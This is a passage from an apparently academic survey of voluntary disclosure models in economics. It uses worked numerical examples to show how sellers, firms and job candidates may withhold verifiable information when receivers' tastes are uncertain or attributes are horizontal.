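- **The share of D.** Silence pays at least 0.5 only if the pool's average on each attribute is at least 0.25. D can therefore make up at most half of the pool.
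- **The degree of risk aversion.** Suppose the payoff is the rating raised to a power *r*, where *r* = 1 is risk neutrality and *r* = 0.5 is the square root. With D as common as the others, A stays only if *r* is below about 0.63.
- **The sender's doubt.** If he gives probability *π* to the receiver caring about attribute 1, A gets *π* by disclosing and B gets 1 − *π*. Both stay with D only if *π* is between about 0.42 and 0.58. Without D the range is wider, from about 0.29 to 0.71.
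- **How one-sided the receiver is.** So far she has ignored one attribute completely. If she puts 0.9 on one attribute and 0.1 on the other, A gets about 0.63 by disclosing, and he leaves the pool that contains D.

The last condition is the most demanding. If D is as common as A and B, the larger weight has to be at least 0.97. A receiver with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would sustain silence only if D made up no more than a fifth of the pool. So silence is still possible when there is a worst type, but only if the sender fears two sharply opposed kinds of receiver or the worst type is rare.

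### A pass mark instead of a square root

Often a sender only needs his rating to reach some threshold. Suppose his payoff is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. If A and B disclose, each passes half the time, whatever the threshold. Their payoff from silence depends on the threshold and on who else is silent.

| Silent types | Rating after silence | Mark of 0.4 | Mark of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.5 | all pass | all fail |
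| A, B, D | 0.33 | all fail | all fail |
| A, B, C, D | 0.41 | all pass | all fail |

With only A and B pooled, a sender facing a pass mark of 0.4 does better to stay silent, because he is then certain to pass, while disclosure gives him only an even chance. If the mark is 0.6, he does better to disclose, because he still has an even chance of passing and is certain to fail if he stays silent. The same sender therefore avoids risk when the pass mark is low and takes it when the mark is high.

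With D in the pool, silence fails at both marks, so A and B disclose. The mark would have to be one third or lower for A, B and D all to stay silent. Under the square root, D lowered the value of silence but did not eliminate it.

At a mark of 0.4, all four types can pass by staying silent if type C joins them, because their average is 0.41. C would also pass by disclosing, so he neither gains nor loses by helping the others. At a mark of 0.6 he would fail if he stayed silent, so he discloses. If C discloses at the lower mark, one of A and B can still help D by staying silent with him. For example, if only B and D are silent, a receiver who cares about attribute 2 rates them at 0.5, so B passes half the time, just as he would by disclosing.

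Some of this pooling doesn't depend on attributes or weightings. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) changes Milgrom's game mainly by giving the receiver only a finite number of actions. She then can't adjust her response to every small change in her belief, so pools can survive even when quality is a single number. Suppose quality is 1 or 0, equally likely, and the mark is 0.4. If both types stay silent, they are rated 0.5 and both pass. The good seller is indifferent between disclosure and silence because he passes either way. An unknown weighting makes sellers strictly prefer silence, because at the same mark A and B would each lose half their chance of passing if they disclosed.

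### Extreme types stay silent and middling types disclose

In Bond and Zeng's main example, a firm is selling securities and knows how variable its cash flow is, but investors don't. Some investors want high variance and others want low variance, and the firm doesn't know which kind it faces. Variance is a single trait, but it resembles the trade-off between a good battery and a good screen because what pleases one kind of investor puts off the other.

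A firm that discloses can't be sure what price it will get. The uncertainty is greatest for firms with very high or very low variance, because the two kinds of investor disagree most about them. A firm in the middle gets a similar price from either. In the equilibrium that Bond and Zeng describe, firms at both extremes stay silent and firms in the middle disclose. Investors correctly infer that a silent firm is extreme, but they can't tell whether its variance is high or low. The price they pay reflects an average of the two extremes, so it depends little on which kind of investor is buying.

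Here an investor who hears nothing knows that the firm is unusual, and it may be just what she is looking for. In the familiar case of costly disclosure, silence instead means that quality is below some threshold.

Middling firms, which need no insurance, have a reason to disclose only if silence is slightly worse for them. If type C had been (0.5,0.5), he would have received 0.707 whether he disclosed or stayed silent with A and B, so he would have been indifferent. In the earlier example, D could make silence worse. Investors' risk aversion can also do this, because an investor who doesn't know which extreme she is buying will pay less.

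An example with five firms shows how the two kinds of risk aversion interact. Let *x* be a firm's variance, measured from the middle of the range, and suppose the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally common. After disclosure, an investor who likes variance pays 1 + *x* and one who dislikes it pays 1 − *x*. The firm thinks the two types of investor are equally likely, and its payoff is again the square root of the price. The expected payoff from disclosing is 1 for the middle firm, about 0.966 for the firms at ±0.5, and 0.707 for the firms at ±1.

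When the silent firms are evenly balanced around the middle, investors of both kinds pay 1 minus a discount. The discount is *k* times the average squared distance of the silent firms from the middle, where *k* is larger when investors are more risk-averse.

| *k* | Firms that stay silent | Price after silence | Payoff from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.5 and ±1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | ±1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
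| 0.6 | none | 0.40, if the firms at ±1 tried it | 0.63 |

As investors become more risk-averse, the pool shrinks toward the extremes and then disappears. The firms' own risk aversion has the opposite effect. A risk-neutral firm expects a price of 1 from disclosing, whatever its variance, so it would leave the pool at any positive *k*.

Bond and Zeng (2022) state as general results of their model that more risk aversion among firms reduces disclosure and more among the audience increases it. The effects are opposite because silence moves risk from the firm, which no longer has to worry about the investor's tastes, to the investor, who has to worry about what she is buying. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds a similar effect for investors in a model where disclosure itself is noisy. Their risk aversion lowers the threshold above which firms disclose, although the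 model can still have more than one equilibrium.

A sender can be unsure of the receiver's tastes for several reasons. A politician deciding whether to release his tax returns may not know whether voters want to see a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one that would excuse how little tax he paid. A takeover target may not know whether its technology would complement a bidder's or duplicate it. A firm may know the tastes of both investors and the tax authority, but not which of them will read its report. Bond and Zeng use the model to explain why some firms don't publish breakdowns of their earnings, executives' pay, or their environmental and social performance.

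They also find that firms disclose less when rules require them to disclose to everyone or not at all. This is probably because a firm that can talk to audiences separately can tell each one what it will welcome, whereas a public statement also reaches people who will dislike it. A rule meant to give all investors equal access to information can therefore leave all of them less informed.

*If Not Certain Be Vague*, a study of climate reporting presented by Giulia Sargiacomo of the Rotman School of Management, tests the theory on questionnaires that firms submit to CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project. CDP keeps a list of investors who have publicly asked for climate information. The study measures a firm's uncertainty by the share of its stock held by institutions that are not on the list. Firms where this share was higher left more questions blank or answered them vaguely. The pattern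 was stronger among firms whose environmental performance was very good or very bad, as Bond and Zeng predict.

The first of those findings has a simpler explanation. Investors who haven't asked for climate data may not want any, and a firm may skip questions that its owners don't care about. The behavior of the extreme firms is harder to explain that way, since a very clean firm would have no special reason to be vague just because its owners were indifferent. When CDP introduced an annual fee for investors on its list, firms with more uncertainty cut back on blank and vague answers more than other firms did, which also supports the theory. Vague answers fit the model less well than blanks, but investors learn no more from a vague answer that any firm could give than from silence.

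### Firms that do not know how investors will respond

In Bond and Zeng's model, firms are unsure what investors like, but a firm can face the same kind of lottery even when everybody likes the same thing. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, call the general problem "investor response uncertainty" and trace it through several earlier models.

In *Voluntary disclosure of information when firms are uncertain of investor response*, Suijs (2007) models a firm that needs capital from an investor who can also put money into a risk-free asset or another risky venture. As Ebert and Schneider (2017) describe the model, the firm can't predict the investor's response because she has private information about the other venture. In the equilibrium with partial disclosure, the firm withholds both good and bad information, and discloses average information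 to draw her money away from the risk-free asset.

In Suijs's model, as in Bond and Zeng's, senders stay silent at both extremes and disclose in the middle. But in Bond and Zeng's model, very high and very low variance each appeal to some receivers, whereas in Suijs's, all investors prefer good information to bad. The risk for his firms is that an investor has seen a better option, not that the investor has unusual tastes.

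An earlier version, Suijs (2001), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, reaches a different result from a related setup. Two firms compete for one unit of an investor's capital. Each firm's return is a fixed amount above or below some industry level. A firm knows its own return exactly, but because only the investor knows the industry level, the firm can't tell whether that return is good by the standards of its industry.

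Suppose returns are high enough that the investor would never put her money elsewhere. If both firms are silent, she gives each of them half. If only one discloses, she gives it everything when its return is above the industry level and nothing when it is below. Like type A, the firm's manager must choose between a certain half and a gamble between everything and nothing. If his payoff is proportional to the square root of the capital he raises, he prefers silence unless he is at least 71% sure that his return is the high one. In Suijs's numerical example, every such firm is 69% sure, so firms that probably have the high return stay silent.

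Firms with lower returns disclose because silence is risky for them too. In the example, the outside option returns 1, and a firm with a return of 1.3 may be 0.5 above or below the industry level. If 1.3 is the high return, the industry level is only 0.8, and an investor who hears nothing will put all her money elsewhere. If 1.3 is the low return, the industry level is 1.8, and she will invest half of her money in the silent firm. Because silence no longer guarantees investment, such a firm would disclose even if it were only 42% sure of being the better kind.

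Firms disclose bad news and withhold good news, the reverse of the usual pattern. Suijs also proves that the usual pattern cannot occur here. If only firms with high returns disclosed, the investor would take silence as a bad sign, and firms with lower returns would disclose as well.

Even so, full disclosure is always an equilibrium in his model, supported by the investor's belief that any silent firm has the low return. He cautions that she must be certain of this. Suppose one firm discloses a low return and the other stays silent. The silent firm can't be worse, so unless she is certain that its return is also low, she should put all her money into it. A firm that foresees this may stay silent.

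Silence also requires that firms with very high returns remain unsure whether they are above the industry level. If industry levels follow a normal distribution, extremely high levels are so rare that a firm with an enormous return can be almost certain its return is higher. It therefore discloses, and unraveling starts from the top as usual. Under distributions where very high levels are less rare, such as the Pareto, even the best firm can't rule out that the industry level is higher than its own return. The same should hold for uncertain weightings. A sender so good on every attribute that any receiver would rate him highly has no reason to pool with silent senders, as type C showed.

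Suijs treats disclosure as a way of dividing risk between firms and investors, and an equilibrium may divide it badly. In another of his examples, all three parties are equally risk-averse and returns are well above the outside option. If returns differ from the industry level by 0.1 and both firms disclose, each firm could pay the investor 0.03 to let them stay silent, and all three would be better off. If returns differ by 0.2 and both firms are silent, the investor could pay each firm 0.03 to disclose, and all three would again be better off. Doubling the gap doubles the difference between the investor's best and worst returns from silent firms, but it doesn't change a disclosing firm's risk, since the firm still receives anywhere from none to all of the investor's capital.

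## Disclosure to buyers with different tastes

A seller who doesn't mind risk can still gain from silence if he must charge every buyer the same price. Suppose each buyer values a working laptop at 0.5 plus its score under her own weighting. The weights *w* that buyers put on battery life are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer who knows that the laptop is (1,0), the one with the good battery, values it at 0.5 + *w*, so valuations run from 0.5 to 1.5. Laptops cost nothing to make, and the seller wants to maximize revenue.

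If the seller discloses (1,0), he can sell to everyone at 0.5 or charge more and lose the buyers who care mostly about screens. His best price is 0.75, which three quarters of buyers accept, so he earns 0.5625 per buyer in the market. Now suppose (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common and both sellers stay silent. Buyers expect 0.5 on each attribute, which gives a score of 0.5 under any weighting. Everyone values the laptop at 1, so the seller charges 1 and sells to all of them.

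The average valuation is 1 in both cases. Silence makes buyers' valuations more alike, so a single price can capture everything they are willing to pay. If the seller could charge each buyer her own valuation, he would also earn an average of 1 per buyer by disclosing, so he would gain nothing from silence.

A worst type doesn't necessarily break up this pool. Suppose (0,0) and (1,1) also exist and all four laptops are equally common. The seller of (1,1) discloses and charges 1.5. If the other three stay silent, every buyer values a silent seller's laptop at about 0.83, still well above 0.5625. The sellers of (1,0) and (0,1) would stay in the pool even if (0,0) made up seven eighths of it. The pool that relied on risk aversion broke up much more easily.

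Silence depends on buyers having substantially different tastes. If the weights run only from 0.4 to 0.6, the seller of (1,0) can disclose, charge 0.9 and sell to everyone, so he would leave a pool in which (0,0) made up more than a fifth. If every buyer put more than half the weight on battery life, he could disclose and sell to all of them at a price above 1, so he would leave even a pool without (0,0).

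### Central products disclose and extreme ones don't

*Disclosing Multiple Product Attributes* (Sun, 2011) models a monopolist whose product has a vertical attribute, its quality *v*, and a horizontal one, its position *l* on a line from 0 to 1. Buyers are spread evenly along the line, and a buyer at *c* values the product at *v* − |*c* − *l*|, its quality minus her mismatch with it. The two laptops have *v* = 1.5 and sit at opposite ends of the line. A seller who discloses either one earns *v*²/4, or 0.5625. Without disclosure, if buyers think the two ends equally likely, each expects a mismatch of one half, and the seller earns *v* − 0.5, or 1.

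Sun first assumes that buyers know the product's quality but only the seller knows its position. By Proposition 2, a full-disclosure equilibrium always exists. In it, buyers assume that a silent seller's product is as far from the middle as possible, so no seller gains by staying silent. Buyers must settle on one end, because if they believed only that the product was at one end or the other, the seller would earn 1 by staying silent and would do so.

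By Proposition 3, every other equilibrium has a cutoff *f*, greater than 0 and at most one half, and the seller discloses if and only if his position is between *f* and 1 − *f*. A seller near the center has more to gain from disclosing because no buyer is very far from his product. All silent sellers earn the same amount, since any who earned less could copy the price of one who earned more. They earn as much as a seller at the cutoff would earn by disclosing.

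With *v* = 1.5, even a seller whose product is in the exact middle earns only 1 by disclosing. If positions are distributed symmetrically, there is an equilibrium in which a seller at any other position stays silent, charges 1 and sells to every buyer. The seller in the middle discloses only because Sun assumes that an indifferent seller does.

Sellers have less reason to disclose their position when buyers know that quality is high. Comparing disclosure with silence for a product at the end of the line shows this.

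| Known quality | Revenue if the seller discloses | Revenue if both ends are pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Silence is more profitable for sellers at the ends of the line once quality exceeds 2 − √2, or about 0.59. A seller of a mediocre product needs some buyers who are sure that it suits them, but a seller of a very good product wants to sell to everybody, and disclosure would force him to cut his price to attract buyers who learn that it doesn't suit them. At a quality of 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which sellers in the middle half of the line disclose and those in the outer quarters stay silent. At 1.5, sellers along almost the whole line can stay silent. Sun's Proposition 5 shows more generally that, in the most profitable symmetric equilibrium, the range of silent positions never shrinks as known quality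 rises.

Sun offers some evidence from magazines, whose free trials reveal things like the balance of text and pictures. Of the 100 best sellers on Amazon in November 2006, 49 offered free trials. Of the 13 that had recently won a national award for general excellence, only 4 offered one. That fits the prediction, but the sample is small. If awards had nothing to do with trials, a count of 4 or fewer would still occur by chance about one time in seven. Well-known magazines may also have less need to advertise in any form.

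### When quality is private too

Buyers of a new product may know neither its quality nor its position. Sun assumes that the seller must then disclose both or neither, as with a free trial. In any equilibrium with some silence, sellers of central products still disclose. But the effect of quality is reversed, and the range of positions at which sellers disclose now widens as quality rises, because sellers of better products want to prove their quality.

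Even the best seller may stay silent, though. Suppose quality is 1.5 or 1, position is at one end or the other, and all four combinations are equally likely. If nobody discloses, buyers expect a quality of 1.25 and a mismatch of one half, so every seller can charge 0.75 and sell to everyone. The better seller could prove his quality, but he would also have to reveal his position and would earn only 0.5625. If the lower quality were 0.5, the price without disclosure would fall to 0.5, and he would earn more by disclosing.

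These results suggest that a high-quality seller may offer trials when his product is new and stop once it has a reputation, while a low-quality seller may do the reverse.

Sun applies the same distinction to products with several vertical attributes. A health plan may be strong on eye exams and weak on child care. Its average quality is vertical, but how that quality is divided among services is horizontal, because members need different services. An insurer with a balanced plan may therefore disclose its quality while an insurer with a better but more lopsided plan does not, so buyers can't assume that disclosed plans are better.

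### When full disclosure is the only outcome

*When does a firm disclose product information?* (Koessler and Renault, 2012) studies a firm that chooses a price and what to disclose to a consumer whose tastes are private and need not be represented by a position on a line. If the product's type and the consumer's type are independent, full disclosure is always an equilibrium. Another outcome is also an equilibrium if and only if every type of firm earns at least what it would earn under full disclosure. The silent laptop sellers meet this condition because they earn 0.83, whereas by disclosing, (1,0) and (0,1) would earn 0.5625 and (0,0) would earn 0.5.

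When the seller's type is independent of the buyer's, every seller has the same beliefs about demand. If production costs are also the same, all sellers agree on which types are profitable to pass for, so the masquerade graph has no cycle. When the two types are correlated, sellers may disagree, and a cycle becomes possible.

Koessler and Renault also give a condition on the match function, which records how much each type of consumer values each type of product. The condition is necessary and sufficient for full disclosure to be the only equilibrium outcome, whatever the firm's costs and the players' initial beliefs about each other's types. It covers products that differ in quality and allows some differences in taste. Koessler and Skreta (2019), in *Selling with evidence*, call valuations that meet it "pairwise monotonic".

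One can see why the pattern of valuations matters by asking when silence fails to pay. There are two simple cases, if types are independent and costs are zero:

- **All buyers agree on which product is better.** Buyers then value the best product in a pool at least as highly as the pool itself. Its seller can disclose, charge the same price and lose no customers.
- **Every product appeals to the buyers in the same order.** The keenest buyer for one product is then the keenest for all, and so on down the list. At any given price the pool sells to the same group of buyers that its members could each sell to alone, by charging what the least keen buyer in that group would pay. The pool's revenue is the average of what its members would earn that way, so they can't all gain by joining it.

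The laptops (1,0) and (0,1) fit neither case. Buyers disagree about which is better, and the buyer who wants one the most wants the other the least.

Koessler and Skreta give an example that meets Koessler and Renault's condition. Two products are equally likely, and so are two types of buyer.

| Product | Value to buyer 1 | Value to buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 5 | 3 |
| Worse | 1 | 2 |

Buyer 1 values the better product more than buyer 2 does, and buyer 2 values the worse product more than buyer 1 does, but both prefer the better product. Its seller earns 3 by disclosing and selling to both types. If buyers couldn't tell the two products apart, buyer 1 would value either one at 3 and buyer 2 would value it at 2.5, so he could earn at most 2.5. He therefore discloses, and the seller of the worse product earns 1.

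This outcome depends on posted prices. Suppose instead that the seller charges 3 and promises to refund 1 if he fails to prove that the product is the better one. A buyer who agrees before seeing any proof expects to pay 2.5, which is no more than either type of buyer expects the product to be worth. The seller of the better product still earns 3, and the seller of the worse one now earns 2. Koessler and Skreta show that when the seller can prove his exact type and offer any selling scheme, these are the only equilibrium profits in the example. The seller can profit from the buyers' uncertainty even though they agree on which product is better, but he can't do so with a posted price.

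### Revealing the distance but not the side

Sun's seller has to reveal his exact position or nothing. Celik (2014), in *Information Unraveling Revisited*, lets the seller make any true statement about his position, however vague. There is one buyer, whose taste is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, which is equivalent to a market of evenly spread buyers. She values the product at *v* minus *t* times the square of her distance from it, so *t* measures how much she cares about a good match.

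In the equilibrium Celik describes, the buyer always learns how far the product is from the middle but may not learn which side it is on. Suppose the seller says the product is between 0.3 and 0.7. A seller at 0.35 would have named a narrower range, so the buyer concludes that the product is at exactly 0.3 or 0.7. Closeness to the middle works like a vertical attribute and unravels in the usual way. The side can stay hidden because neither side is better on average.

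Hiding which side of the middle the product is on makes it look central, which draws in buyers from the far end. It also leaves the buyer uncertain. With squared distances, this uncertainty lowers her valuation by *t* times the square of the product's distance from the middle. The seller's choice depends on which effect is larger. For *v* = 0.6 and *t* = 1, Celik's formulas give the following expected revenues.

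| Position | Reveals it exactly | Hides the side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.179 | 0.159 |
| 0.3 | 0.310 | 0.323 |
| 0.45 | 0.358 | 0.356 |

A seller at 0.3 does best to hide which side of the middle he is on. He cuts his price from 0.47 to 0.37, and the chance of a sale rises from 66% to 86%. A seller near the middle has little to gain from hiding his side, because his product already appeals to most buyers. A seller at the very end of the line would lose too much from the uncertainty. When *v*/*t* is below about 0.52, every seller reveals his exact position, and when it is above 0.75, only a seller in the exact middle does. So buyers learn less when quality is high or when they aren't particular, much as in Sun's model.

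Celik compares this to travel sites such as Hotwire, which sell hotel rooms by showing a circle on a map and naming the hotel only after the customer has paid.

If the seller knew the buyer's taste, he would disclose everything, because every seller would want to seem as close to her taste as possible and she would take silence as a sign of distance. But the buyer does not want to reveal her taste, because a seller who knew it would charge her the most she was willing to pay.

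Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in Celik's model, because the buyer can respond to "0.3 or 0.7" by concluding that the product is at 0.3. Celik considers this belief unreasonable when hiding the side is profitable, because sellers at both positions would gain equally from making the statement if the buyer took it at face value. Under a refinement called undefeated equilibrium, which rules out such beliefs, only the equilibrium with the hidden side remains.

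### Rivals who would have to cut their prices

Silence can also help competing firms by keeping their products different in buyers' eyes. In the model of Hotz and Xiao, firms A and B sit at opposite ends of a line, and everyone knows their locations. Each firm's quality is high or low with equal probability. The firms know both qualities, but buyers know neither unless the firms disclose. Some buyers, the "quality-lovers," will pay more for higher quality. The others, the "quality-satisficers," want only a product that is good enough.

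The result depends on where the two groups live. Hotz and Xiao suggest thinking of B as a firm in an expensive suburb where people care a lot about quality. Take the extreme case, in which the share of quality-lovers rises steadily from none at A's end to everyone at B's. Suppose that traveling the length of the line costs a buyer 1, that quality-lovers value high quality at 0.9 more than low, and that every buyer buys from one firm or the other. Both firms have high quality, and B has disclosed it. If A stays silent, buyers think its quality equally likely to be high or low. Hotz and Xiao's equations then give these results:

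| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 1.22 | 1.37 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| A discloses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A would lower its own profit by proving that its product is as good as B's. Prices depend on how many buyers are close to indifferent between the firms. If the products seem equally good, the indifferent buyers of both groups are in the middle of the line. If B's product seems better, the indifferent quality-lovers are nearer A, where few quality-lovers live, and the indifferent satisficers are nearer B, where few satisficers live. Fewer buyers would then switch over a small change in price. A firm that raised its price by 0.1 would lose 5% of the market if A had disclosed, but about 4% if A had stayed silent.

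A therefore stays silent if its quality is high. It also stays silent if its quality is low, because proving low quality would drive away the quality-lovers. Buyers learn nothing from its silence and still think the two qualities equally likely. But if B's quality is low, a high-quality A discloses and has the quality-lovers to itself.

If buyers' tastes for quality were unrelated to where they lived, A would earn only 0.43 by staying silent, so it would disclose. Hotz and Xiao measure this relationship on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (the extreme case above). With the values used here, silence is more profitable than disclosure only when the measure is above about 0.56.

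Hotz and Xiao note that American restaurants, hospitals and used-car dealers have opposed rules requiring them to disclose quality, which is odd if good firms disclose anyway. Their model suggests why even good firms might object. But trade associations also represent members with something to hide, and disclosure can be expensive, so the lobbying is weak evidence for this mechanism.

Hotz and Xiao accept that here too, full disclosure can be an equilibrium as well as silence. If buyers were certain that an undisclosed product had low quality, A would have to disclose to keep the quality-lovers.

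Other models of competition predict more disclosure. Dearden, Goldbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Competitive Disclosure of Multiple Product Attributes*, study two firms whose products have two vertical attributes, and find that the firms reveal everything when disclosure is free. Janssen and Teteryatnikova, in *Horizontal product differentiation*, study competing firms that can disclose horizontal attributes, and find that full disclosure is an equilibrium in every case they consider. It is generally the only equilibrium when firms can describe their rivals' products as well as their own and announce their prices at the same time. A firm then can't keep its own attributes secret if a rival gains by revealing them, whereas Sun's monopolist has no rival that could do so.

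## Disclosing a total, a single attribute or nothing

A seller who can make vague but true statements can reveal one thing about a product and hide another. Celik's seller, for example, reveals how far his product is from the middle but not which side it is on. In *Score Disclosure*, Celik and Drugov (2022) find a similar result for a product with two vertical attributes. The seller reveals the average of the two, called the score, but not how far apart they are.

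A product with attributes *q*₁ and *q*₂ is worth *θ*₁*q*₁ + *θ*₂*q*₂ to a buyer. She knows her weights, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, but the seller knows only that they are drawn independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1, which is symmetric and has at most one peak. He has no production costs and sets a single price. The laptop buyers' weights added up to 1, so anyone who cared more about the battery cared less about the screen. Here a buyer may care a lot about both attributes, or about neither.

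### Why balanced products earn more

Suppose every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A buyer values the product (1,0) at *θ*₁, so the seller does best to charge 0.5. Half of buyers accept, and his profit is 0.25 per buyer in the market. A buyer values (½,½) at the average of her two weights. Half of buyers would again pay 0.5, but the seller earns more by charging about 0.41. Two thirds of buyers then accept, and his profit is about 0.27.

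The balanced product earns more because buyers' valuations of it are closer together. A buyer who cares little about one attribute often cares more about the other, and the two partly cancel out. At a price of 0.4, 60% of buyers would buy (1,0) and 68% would buy (½,½). At a price of 0.6, those shares are 40% and 32%. Balance therefore raises sales when the price is below the average valuation of 0.5 and lowers them when the price is above it. With no production costs, the seller's best price is never above the average valuation, so balance always helps him.

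Celik and Drugov's formulas give the following results for products with a score of 0.5. The last column shows how much buyers gain over the price they pay, averaged over everyone in the market.

| Product | Best price | Buyers who accept | Profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| (0.8,0.2) | 0.45 | 56% | 0.253 | 0.129 |
| (0.6,0.4) | 0.40 | 67% | 0.267 | 0.144 |
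| (0.5,0.5) | 0.41 | 67% | 0.272 | 0.137 |

### Revealing only the average

Now suppose that every seller whose product's attributes average 0.5, including the seller of (1,0), discloses only that average. Buyers have no reason to expect one attribute to be better than the other, so they expect 0.5 on each. They are willing to pay as much as they would for (½,½), and the seller of (1,0) earns 0.272 instead of 0.25.

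No seller with this score gains by saying more. The seller of (0.6,0.4) would earn only 0.267 if he proved both attributes, and the seller of (½,½) would earn 0.272 whether or not he proved both. The pool is worth exactly as much as its best member, so he has no reason to leave it. In the guessing game with one number, the best type left every pool because it was worth less than he was.

Unraveling reveals a seller's total score but not the balance between his two attributes. Doubling both attributes doubles what every buyer will pay, so a seller who reveals only his score earns about 0.54 times that score. A seller with a score of 0.6 can earn 0.327 by revealing it, so he won't pool with sellers at 0.5. If a seller says only that his score is at least 0.5, buyers therefore assume that it is exactly 0.5.

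A risk-neutral sender was indifferent about proving his list of qualities when his index, calculated with average weights, tied with another sender's. In Celik and Drugov's model, however, the seller strictly prefers to hide an imbalance between qualities, because he must set a single price without knowing how much weight the buyer gives each one.

It matters that both attributes have the same distribution. If batteries were usually better than screens, buyers who heard only the average would expect the battery to be better than the screen, and the seller of a balanced laptop would want to prove it was balanced.

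Total silence is not an equilibrium. If both attributes are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and nobody discloses, every seller earns 0.272, but the seller of (1,1) could earn 0.544 by disclosing. A seller who had to choose a policy before learning his product's quality would expect the same profit from total silence as from revealing the score, because profit is proportional to the score and the gains to better products from disclosure offset the losses to worse ones. He would expect less from full disclosure, about 0.2625, because buyers would see every imbalance.

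Hiding the balance between attributes can help or hurt buyers. At a fixed price it hurts them, because they make worse choices with less information, but the price also changes. The seller of (1,0) cuts his price from 0.50 to 0.41, and buyers' average gain rises from 0.125 to 0.137. The seller of (0.6,0.4) raises his slightly, and their gain falls from 0.144 to 0.137. Celik and Drugov find that when the weights and the attributes are both uniformly distributed, revealing only the score raises the sum of profits and buyers' gains.

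Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. Suppose buyers who hear only that the average is 0.4 assume that the product is (0.8,0), the most lopsided one possible. The seller of (0.6,0.2) would then earn 0.200 by revealing only the average and 0.204 by revealing both attributes, so he reveals both. Celik and Drugov reject this equilibrium using undefeated equilibrium, the same refinement that Celik used.

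Sellers can also reveal some other total in equilibrium. For example, a seller could reveal only how much profit his product would earn under full disclosure. The product (1,0) would then pool with balanced products that have a slightly lower score. Celik and Drugov think the simple average is the most natural choice, because it works for any distribution of weights that fits their assumptions. The alternatives depend on buyers' tastes and on what buyers believe about the distribution of quality. Celik and Drugov add that with more than two attributes, the seller has even more to gain by revealing only the score.

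### Which sellers still reveal everything

In the 2022 draft's main model, every seller reveals only the score. In the published version, *Score Disclosure* (Celik and Drugov, 2025), a seller does so only if the score is high enough, or if his two attributes are similar and the score is not too low. Otherwise he discloses both attributes.

Production costs probably explain the change, though the abstract of the published version doesn't give a reason. An extension in the 2022 draft includes these costs and shows the same pattern. A seller with higher costs charges a higher price, and once the price is above the average valuation, he depends on enthusiasts. A lopsided product has more of them, so he now wants buyers to know that it is lopsided.

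Suppose each unit costs 0.2 to produce and the weights are again uniform. The draft's demand formula then gives these profits:

| Score | Profit from revealing only the score | Profit from proving the most lopsided product with that score | Who reveals only the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.283 | 0.276 | everyone |
| 0.5 | 0.151 | 0.160 | sellers whose better attribute is at most about 0.7 |
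| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.067 | no one, except perhaps the seller of (0.3,0.3) |

At a score of 0.5, the seller of (0.8,0.2) chooses to prove both attributes, which earns him 0.153. The seller of (0.6,0.4) would earn 0.150 that way and prefers to reveal only the score. Because the seller of (0.2,0.8) also proves both attributes, buyers still expect 0.5 on each attribute from the sellers who reveal only the score. Those sellers therefore earn as much as before, and the lopsided sellers' disclosures don't lead them to disclose more.

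Among products with a score of 0.3, the most balanced one, (0.3,0.3), is the least profitable. If a seller reveals only this score, buyers who assume the worst will assume he has that product. When production was free, the worst case was the most lopsided product. The worst-case type can therefore change with the seller's costs even if every product stays the same.

The seller follows the same rule when somebody else sets the price. He reveals only the score if the price is below the score, and both attributes if the price is above it. Celik and Drugov suggest that universities with low regulated tuition will therefore tend to publish average scores instead of more detail. The rule resembles the one for a sender facing a pass mark. It also fits Sun's result that known high quality discourages disclosure, since buyers in Celik and Drugov's model know the quality once the score has unraveled.

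### All or nothing

Sellers can hide the balance in this model only because they can state the score without stating the attributes. Suppose production is free again, the four laptops (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) are equally common, and each seller must prove which one he has or stay silent. The seller of (1,1) discloses. If the other three stayed silent, buyers would expect one third on each attribute, and each silent seller would earn about 0.18. The seller of (1,0) can earn 0.25 by disclosing, so he discloses too. The seller of (0,1) then does the same, and unraveling is complete because buyers can infer that a silent seller has (0,0).

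If sellers can also prove that exactly one attribute is good, the sellers of (1,0) and (0,1) can both do that and earn 0.272. This extra message separates them from (0,0) without revealing which of the two laptops they have, so buyers learn less than they would if it were unavailable. Without this message, the two sellers would stay silent only if (0,0) made up less than about 8% of the pool. Otherwise, the gain from looking balanced, 0.272 instead of 0.25, is too small to make up for being mistaken for (0,0).

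However, an all-or-nothing rule doesn't always lead to full disclosure. Martini (2018), in *Essays in market and mechanism design*, studies voluntary disclosure by a sender who cannot commit to what he will reveal. According to Celik and Drugov, each type of sender in the model must disclose everything or nothing, and preferences are convex, meaning that a blend of two equally good options is at least as good as either one. They report that "high types on both dimensions pool together while others fully disclose."

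That description is ambiguous. If it means that the silent senders are strong on both attributes, silence would be a sign of quality. In a model where every sender wants a high rating, weak senders would then stay silent too. The description makes more sense if it means that senders strong on one attribute pool with senders strong on the other.

Convex preferences can sustain such a pool. Suppose an employer is hiring a large team and cares about the team's average on each of two skills. She rates a group of candidates by multiplying her estimates of their two average skills and taking the square root. A candidate who proves that his skills are (0.9, 0.1) gets a rating of 0.3, and so does one who proves that his are (0.1, 0.9). If both stay silent, she expects an average of 0.5 on each skill and rates them at 0.5. A candidate with skills of (0.6, 0.6) discloses them, because doing so gets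 him a rating of 0.6.

If there is also a candidate with (0,0), as common as the others, he stays silent, and the employer's rating of silent candidates falls to 0.33. The two lopsided candidates still stay silent, because disclosing would get them a rating of only 0.3. Silence helps them even though they know exactly how she weighs the skills, don't mind risk and have no price to set, because she values balance and together they look balanced.

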